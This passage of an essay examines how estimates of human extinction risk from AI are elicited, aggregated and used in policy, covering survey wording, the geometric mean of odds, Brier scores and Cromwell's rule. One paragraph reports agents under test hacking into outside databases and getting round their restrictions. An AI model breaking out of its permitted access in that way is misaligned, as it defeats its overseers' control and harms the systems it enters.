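Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer he gave of about 1 in 50,000. He warned that one success doesn't show that examples help on average. Researchers can test that for risks like stings and lightning, where the answer is known, but not for human extinction from AI.

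At the time of the interview, FRI hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or AI experts. The effect should be weaker for both groups, since superforecasters are used to odds and most of the experts already had views about AI risk. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower the experts' 3% to 1 in 20,000.

### Does a researcher's 5% mean 5%?

The same worry applies to the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents may think in whole numbers from 0 to 100 when asked for a percentage, and write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' methods FAQ that such a person would more naturally write 0% or 1%. And if 5% stands for less than 1%, it is unclear what the many researchers who wrote 10% or 50% meant. Grace accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting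 them would not change the median.

She also notes that, as far as she knows, FRI's result has been found only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. If comparing AI with other rare events lowered people's estimates, she would expect researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI to give lower numbers than other researchers, since they have had more time to make such comparisons. Instead, their numbers are similar to those of other researchers or somewhat higher.

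The argument about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but weaker against answers like Khan's, where someone picks a percentage that sounds small without comparing it with anything. The argument from long thought is weaker still, because people already worried about AI have more reason to think about it. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could ask some researchers for a percentage and others for "1 in X", and show the list of rare events to half of each group. This would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, which FRI's design couldn't do.

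### Every task or every occupation

In the December 2024 survey of researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job no later than they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do.

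The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents who were asked about full automation first considered particular occupations one at a time, which may have made them think of difficult cases. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know how much either difference matters. A simpler possibility is that respondents took "task" to mean something short and well defined, such as a test question, and "occupation" to mean everything a surgeon or a teacher does in a year.

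This affects estimates of extinction risk because many people expect the danger to begin once such machines exist. If the risk is 1% a year from that point, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 44% if the machines arrive in 2042, but about 2% if they arrive in 2098. The same researcher could give either estimate, depending on which question about timing they had in mind.

### Guessing what the panel will say

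In 2025, FRI asked its standing panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But FRI had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised three objections, two of which led FRI to change its report. FRI quickly accepted that a scenario can match reality better than the other options without having come true as described. The objection to treating the predictions of the panel, called LEAP, as probabilities took longer to resolve. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, sets it out in full. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get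 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is sure that the evidence will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both can answer 23%, but the first sees a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees no chance of that. The first could also reasonably answer 0%, since that is the most likely share. FRI changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

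FRI asked forecasters to predict the panel's votes because it can count those votes and reward accurate predictions, while no measurement will settle whether progress was "rapid". There is also some evidence that this method can produce accurate forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and others to predict real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

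Karger told 80,000 Hours that the method depends on whose answers people are predicting. Someone guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated question will probably say 50%, whatever they believe themselves. More importantly, the forecasters in the experiment were predicting other people's forecasts, while FRI's panellists were predicting how people would label the world in 2030. The experiment supports asking such questions, but it doesn't justify treating a share of votes as a probability.

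### Delphi rounds

People also give different answers because they understand a question differently or haven't heard a relevant argument. The Delphi method is meant to remove such differences. Experts give their answers and reasons anonymously, then read one another's responses and may revise their own. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity prevents a famous expert's opinion from carrying extra weight.

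Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For AI risks within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. They did this once assuming governments and companies carry on as they do now, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

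Under the first assumption, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a figure that news charts have since reproduced. With the pragmatic efforts, that estimate fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these efforts short to avoid influencing the answers, so the experts may have imagined quite different efforts.

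These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which required more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. A storm as costly as Hurricane Katrina would pass the financial threshold. The AI experts in FRI's tournament gave only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%, and that the results describe what experts believe, not how often such events happen.

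The experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable various groups and industries are. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of the answers were within one point of the median. The experts often agreed about who was extremely vulnerable, but not about which dangers were most worrying. Each expert named three top concerns, and the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists.

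A Delphi study can show whether experts still disagree after exchanging reasons, but even if they come to agree, they may be wrong. Anonymity stops them from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still see the majority's view and move towards it.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organiser asks each expert a set of questions, often ten or more, whose answers the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

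Cooke then calculates two scores. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their probabilities were accurate. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth on five questions out of ten scores close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is very poor. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real question. For example, if an expert with 80% of the weight says 1% and an expert with the other 20% says 20%, the weighted average is 4.8%, compared with a simple average of 10.5%.

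Atanasov (2023) cites research suggesting that a group's accuracy may depend more on the skill of its forecasters than on the method of questioning them or combining their answers. Testing forecasters' skill is therefore a sensible use of effort.

But the test has to resemble the real question. A volcanologist who can estimate measurements from past eruptions probably has knowledge that helps with the next one, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Tetlock notes that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good substitutes for the outcome are hard to find. Organisers could use questions about AI progress, but FRI found almost no relationship between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and estimates of long-term risk. The choice of subject could also decide the result in advance, since questions on AI benchmarks would favour the tournament's AI experts and questions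 on carbon capture would favour the superforecasters.

Small probabilities make it harder to test a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the true probability of each event is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%, so the result is only weak evidence about which probability is right. With three hundred events, the chances would be 5% and 74%, which would make the test much more informative, but few experts would answer that many questions. Someone who can tell 1% from 0.1% for weather or insurance might still be unable to do it for AI.

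Karger proposes that forecasters build up to the hard questions gradually. Nobody knows what the annual risk of being killed by lightning will be in fifty years, because technology may change it, but today's rate is still a useful guide. Forecasters could practise on a series of such questions, with the past less relevant to each one than to the one before. The last step, to an event with no past cases, would still be much larger than the others.

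### Three ways to combine the same forecasts

Suppose five people put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 95%. Their mean is 24.2% and their median is 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, requires converting each probability to odds, *p* divided by (1 − *p*). The five odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 19. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

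(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 19)^(1/5) ≈ 0.048,

and converting this back gives a probability of 0.048/1.048, or about 4.6%.

The rules respond very differently when one person changes their mind.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 95% | 24.2% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Lowest changed to 0.000001% | 24.2% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Highest changed to 99.9999% | 25.2% | 5% | 30% |

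The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters is right, that each is equally likely to be, and that there is no way to find out which. It is also the natural choice for calculating expected deaths under those assumptions. The main objection is that one alarmed person can dominate the result, as here, where the 95% forecast contributes 19 of the 24.2 percentage points. But the mean should be that high if that person has a one in five chance of being right; otherwise, the mistake was to give everyone equal weight.

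The median best describes what a typical member of the group thinks, and a single extreme answer can hardly move it. It is less suitable as a probability to act on, because it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from the middle. The 20% forecaster could switch to 99% without changing it. The median is also unstable in a group with two camps. FRI's adversarial collaboration had eleven sceptics with a median of 0.12% and eleven worried participants with a median of 20%. If the two camps' estimates didn't overlap, the median of all 22 would have fallen in the gap between them, and one extra participant could have moved it to the edge of either camp.

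The medians of the parts needn't add up to the median of the whole. Suppose three people estimate the probability of extinction through misuse of AI and through AI takeover, and treat the two as mutually exclusive. The first gives them 1% and 10%, the second 10% and 1%, and the third 1% and 1%. The median for each route is 1%, but the median for both together is 11%. Means always add up when the routes are mutually exclusive.

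The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose all five people learn something that triples the odds of extinction. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.6% in either order, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 31.5% if they update first and 48.9% if they combine first.

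The geometric mean of odds also treats the difference between 0.01% and 1% as large, while that difference barely affects the simple average. On questions whose outcomes are known, simple averages of many forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so events given a low average probability happen even less often than forecast. The geometric mean of odds is usually more extreme in such cases, which is a point in its favour. But most of that evidence comes from events far more common than one in a million.

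The geometric mean can give too much weight to differences between very small probabilities. In the example, one person's change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million cut the group's estimate to a sixth, although both answers might express the same feeling that extinction won't happen. FRI's public survey suggests that such small numbers can depend heavily on the format of the question. In the tournament, at least a tenth of the superforecasters put extinction from AI at one in five million or less. The geometric mean makes sense for people who can explain why they chose one tiny probability over another, and probably few of those forecasters could.

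A single answer of 0% breaks the rule, because it makes the whole product zero. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave that answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Anyone using the rule would have to replace the zeros with a small number they choose themselves. If exactly one in twenty answers were zero, replacing the zeros with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would raise the group's odds by about 40%.

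## Are the estimates reliable enough to guide policy?

An estimate that can change 600,000-fold with the format of the question is a poor basis for a law. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound method for producing such a number, whatever the format, so governments shouldn't rely on one. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to help companies. When they republished the essay in 2026, after p(doom) had become a public topic, they added a preface saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous and that they didn't suspect forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

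### Three ways to back up a probability

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a trusted model, or pointing to a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for human extinction from AI.

Counting works well for many ordinary risks. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of car insurance, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. The way societies have handled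 other dangerous technologies is some evidence about how they will handle AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they think these cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. But comparisons that all sound reasonable can give estimates from a few percent to well over half, so they can't establish a single number.

A good model can give a probability for something nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The main unknowns about AI are technological progress and how people will govern AI, and no tested theory covers either. Joe Carlsmith divides his estimate into six steps,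 as a model might, but the probability he gives each step is a judgement.

Even plentiful data may be of little use for estimating the most extreme outcomes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a regular curve that described the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the death of the whole human race. This gave a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over fifty years. The blogger doesn't take the result seriously, because the curve fits the data over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times lower.

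Without past cases or a model, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay, accepts such percentages as long as everyone reads them as degrees of confidence, not lottery odds.

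The remaining reason to trust an estimate would be the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record doesn't make the prediction more credible, because being good at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. They think extinction by AI is similarly unlike anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

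### Why a good record can hide a bad estimate

Suppose a forecaster did have a long record on relevant questions. It would still be hard to tell whether their small probabilities were right. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

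*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, so the expected penalty for a wrong forecast is (*p* − *q*)². If the true chance is 0.1% and someone says 1%, that penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081 per question. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads has a penalty of 0.01, about 123 times as large. A forecaster who is slightly better on ordinary political questions can therefore exaggerate every rare danger by a factor of ten and still have the better record.

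Narayanan and Kapoor take this further by imagining two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always states it. The other does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If each answers a separate set of questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first forecaster needs about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first needs about a hundred million.

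These totals are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. When forecasters answer the same questions, as in a tournament, most of that luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, the Brier score would then require about 80,000 questions instead of a trillion. The 2022 tournament had 172, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that track records can't detect this kind of error in practice.

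They also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster does best to answer near the top of their range. The best answer is actually the mean, so someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%. A government calculating expected deaths would also need the mean, so the rule hasn't inflated the estimate.

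Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if any of the tournament's estimates deserved trust, the superforecasters' did, because forecasting specialists had outperformed experts in earlier research. This view has less support now, since the AI experts have done better than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about AI progress.

### Where engineers can test small probabilities

Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors routinely work with probabilities far below 1%. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours to check this, so engineers count how often parts fail in tests and in service, and combine the results. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand starts, and their failures are independent, both fail about once in a million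 starts.

The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that parts fail independently. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. An estimate that treats generator failures as independent would make such an event look almost impossible. But engineers can learn from accidents and near misses, and the failure counts for each part can still be checked.

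AI developers have some of the same kinds of evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares safety tests of new models to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. Its examples include the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, where agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into outside databases. Incidents like this can show how often a system gets round its restrictions in testing, but not how often that leads to a loss of human control, because no such loss has ever happened. Future systems may also differ from the ones that companies test today. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, know roughly what forces a wing will meet in service.

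### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that doesn't depend on scoring rules. A democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if its adviser has only a hunch. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than others. Their example is restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they have good reason to doubt.

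Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on advocates of restriction because those advocates cite high estimates. The two discuss why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. They say they would change this if people used low estimates to argue for restrictive policies.

This way of assigning the burden treats permission as neutral, but it isn't neutral for the people exposed to the danger. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz points out that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions. If a company's work put everyone at a 1% risk of death, a government that allowed it would also owe its citizens an explanation. So the democratic principle is a good reason to demand arguments along with any number, but it doesn't automatically favour fewer rules.

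### Doing nothing is also a bet

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that guesses are unavoidable. A government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it has to assume something about the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the assumption down. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

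The first part of this is clearly right, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor too. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus responds by asking how large that increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asked whether, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

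Crowds of informed people do well on many questions, but nobody has shown that they do well at estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and she would often prefer urgent, more dedicated analysis to action based on the exact figures. Giving an explicit number lets other people argue with it, but it can also make a weak guess look like a measurement.

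The Metaculus reply cites the site's forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a success. On 15 December 2021, forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. This rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing confident and contradictory predictions. The case is a good example of what a number can add to words like "distinct possibility". But a single success, picked after the fact, is weak evidence of skill. Forecasters could also follow troop movements from week to week, and they learned the answer within months.

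### When a rough range is enough

A reader of Richard Hanania's newsletter argues that it makes little difference whether the risk is 2% or 17%, because either is so high that governments should try to cut it by several orders of magnitude. More generally, a commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out at which probabilities the decision would change. If every plausible estimate lies between two of those thresholds, the commenter argues, making the estimate more precise is a waste of effort.

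Whether this works depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction, and a government counts only the eight billion people alive now. If it considers the cost of the measure as bad as eight million deaths, or 0.1% of humanity, the measure is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.5 × 8 billion > 8 million,

which means any risk above 0.2%. The decision is then the same at 2% and at 17%. But if the cost is as bad as 400 million deaths, perhaps because the measure would delay cures for common diseases, the threshold rises to 10%. A government should then reject the measure at 2% and adopt it at 17%.

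The reply is therefore strongest for inexpensive measures, which provoke the least opposition anyway. It is much weaker for a long halt to AI development, the policy people most often defend by quoting a high p(doom). It also starts from a range of 2% to 17%, while published estimates run from under 0.01% to over 99.9%. Someone has to explain why the lower ones aren't plausible, and that is what the two sides disagree about. (Choosing when the range itself is in dispute needs a further decision rule.)

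### What the disagreement shows

Grace also replies that disagreement among researchers is itself informative. The surveys show that some people working in AI are worried about extinction, and they would show this even if none of the individual estimates were accurate. If nobody in the field were worried, the public would have a good reason to relax.

Véliz instead writes that the predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and that we can therefore learn little about the world from them. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she has grounds for thinking so, she isn't entirely clueless.

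These two readings are compatible. If well-informed people disagree this much, most of them must be badly wrong, so their numbers are poor measurements. For the same reason, an outsider shouldn't be sure that the lowest number is right. Suppose someone is inclined to put the risk at 0.01%, but gives a 5% chance that the people who say 10% have understood something important. Their overall estimate should be

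0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%,

which is about fifty times higher. The same reasoning should make someone at 99% less certain of doom.

But disagreement counts as evidence only if the people who disagree have some insight into the question. If two people claim that aliens are about to land, their claim is little reason to think a landing is more likely, because they probably have no way of knowing. AI researchers understand how the systems work, which helps them judge some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, but not how governments or armies would respond. Their worry is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show that the probability is 5% or 10%.

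### Low forecasts that depend on regulation

Another reader of Hanania's newsletter pointed out that a forecaster may give a low number because they expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If a government then decides from that number that restrictions are unnecessary, the forecast no longer applies, because it assumed there would be restrictions.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without regulation and 1% with it, and a forecaster thinks regulation is 90% likely. Their overall estimate is

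0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A legislator who sees 2.9%, decides that the danger is small and votes down the regulation has chosen the 20%.

This almost certainly affects some estimates. The 15.ai founder's figure of under 1% assumed that people would always intervene, and some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study lowered their estimates once politicians took notice. Anyone who cites such figures as an argument against intervention has misread them. Some published estimates avoid the problem. For example, New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10% risk of extinction within thirty years if governments don't strongly regulate AI.

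A high forecast can mislead in the opposite way. If a forecaster assumes that nobody will act, their estimate overstates the danger that remains once governments and companies respond as they normally would.

Forecasters can give separate estimates with and without a policy, but it isn't always clear what "without" means. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers contrasts AI with asteroids and climate change. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and a climate scientist can project emissions if nobody tries to cut them. AI companies work on making their systems controllable even without a policy, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no similar baseline in which nobody acts. A forecaster can still estimate the effect of one particular law while leaving everything else as it would have been, so the reader goes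 too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

Asking forecasters for the risk of extinction "if the law passes" can still mislead, because governments are more likely to act when AI already looks dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, the law has an 80% chance of passing and would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. If it is safe, there is no risk, and the law has a 20% chance of passing. The risk of extinction is then 8% if the law passes and 4% if it doesn't, even though the law halves the risk when AI is dangerous. Forecasters should estimate how much the law would change the risk, rather than how high the risk is likely to be if the law passes.

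### Harford's question

Tim Harford, an economist who writes about statistics, published his criticism on 22 October 2026. He starts from Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account, which is to define the event precisely, then "set a deadline and wait". Harford remarks that waiting is unsatisfactory when the event would kill everyone.

He sees more promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The project can check its forecasts of small disasters against observed losses, which might also reveal something about larger disasters. But it will still have to extrapolate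 to those, as titotal did with terrorism, and future AI systems may be dangerous in ways that current ones aren't.

Harford's main complaint is about what predictions are for. Some are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Even a sincere and accurate prediction may not help with a decision. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, perhaps correctly, but didn't ask whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about terrorists, an arms race or systems that escape control.

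That argument is stronger against relying on the number alone than against having one at all. The mainframe company needed some idea of demand as well as of what computers would look like. Harford doubts that the ritual exchange of p(doom) figures is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI, but one did begin that way in September 2026, though much of the coverage got the number or its date wrong.

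### Comparisons hold up better than levels

Some conclusions hold even when the numbers behind them are badly wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its public survey, the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI and from any cause both fell more than 500,000-fold. The AI median was still a similar share of the any-cause median, at 40% in one format and 50% in the other. Respondents had no stable idea of how large the total risk was, but they consistently considered AI a large part of it.

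Comparisons between risks that differ by orders of magnitude can also hold despite large errors. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in a hundred million years, or about one chance in a million per century. Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be well above that. This supports spending more on AI risk than on asteroids, if the money would do comparable good. The estimate wouldn't justify ranking AI above a danger judged half as likely, because changes in wording alone have produced bigger differences.

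Numerical estimates also help show where people disagree. The Metaculus reply describes two hypothetical people, one who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first thinks a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day has a 1% chance, but would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise their extinction estimate only to 10.2%. They therefore disagree about cyberattacks as well as extinction.

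It also exposes a mistake in the example. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand risk of extinction if it happens imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, so the first person can't consistently start at one in a million. Someone who had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry them would not have had to notice the inconsistency.

Governments can't tell from the estimates whether the risk is nearer 2% or 17%, so the estimates can't justify a policy that would be right at only one of those figures. When nobody can estimate the probability precisely, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under many conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026),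 they agree with many of their opponents that governments spend far too little on protecting against catastrophes, and accept expected-value calculations for pandemics.

They also note that a well-supported estimate may have little effect on policy. In 2019, shortly before COVID, a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Even after the pandemic, governments have provided only a fraction of the money.

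## What goes wrong when a very low or very high probability is treated as certainty?

Nobody can say whether the risk of extinction from AI is nearer 2% or 17%, but anyone can reject 0% and 100% without knowing the first thing about AI. The reason is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability after learning something new. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

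Suppose someone gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The evidence multiplies the odds by 1,000, so the probability rises to about one in a thousand. A second, separate piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 50%. But someone who started at 0 would stay there, because 1,000 times 0 is still 0. Someone who started at 1 would also be stuck, because they gave the hypothesis no chance of being false and no evidence can raise that chance above 0.

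### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are true or false by logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's letter of August 1650 to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, which begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give a one in a million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, so that he could still change his mind if astronauts came back with cheese.

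In a standard illustration, a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. He picks one, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Tim assumes the stranger picked at random, so his probability that the coin is two-headed starts at one in three and rises to 80% after the three heads. Susan was certain from the start that the coin was fair, so her probability is still 0, and would be after three hundred heads. Evidence usually brings people's estimates closer together, but here each further head moves Tim's estimate further from Susan's.

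At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 0% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A literal 0% would mean that they wouldn't think extinction any more likely even if AI had already killed half of humanity. Most of them surely meant "very small" and would change their minds long before that. But readers who take the 0% literally will wrongly conclude that no evidence could change these researchers' minds.

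### How far away certainty is

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, can measure how much evidence a confident estimate needs. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, shows that taking logarithms turns the multiplication above into addition, so a given piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting odds. Log-odds are given here in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false adds 10 decibels.

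| Probability | Odds | Log-odds in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −40 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −9.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 30 |
| 99.999999% | about 100 million to 1 | 80 |

Going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 91%, though the change looks negligible. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a probability to 1 or lower it to 0. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities, just as infinity isn't an integer. He applies this even to arithmetic, since people sometimes make mistakes about which numbers are prime.

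Mathematicians have good reasons to use 0 and 1 as probabilities. The probabilities of all the possible results of rolling a die have to add up to 1, and the probability of a coin landing both heads and tails on one toss has to be 0. If someone picks a point at random on a line, each point has probability 0, even though the person does pick one of them. Yudkowsky accepts that probability theorists would have to rederive some theorems without these values. His opponents reply that log-odds are only one way of writing probabilities, and that 0 and 1 being awkward to write that way is no reason to give up useful numbers.

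Both sides of this disagreement would avoid setting p(doom) to 0 or 1, because human extinction and human survival are both logically possible.

### When the argument may be wrong

Few people claim to be certain, but many have an argument that ends in a tiny or a huge probability, and adopt that probability as their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is a mistake. An argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability a person should hold is

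P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 10% if it did. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, a thousand times the argument's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would leave the answer at 0.1%, while checking it well enough to cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1% would bring the answer down to 0.01%.

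The correction also works against confident pessimists. If an argument puts doom at 99.9%, with a 5% chance of a flaw and a 30% risk if there is one, then

P(*X*) = 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 ≈ 0.964.

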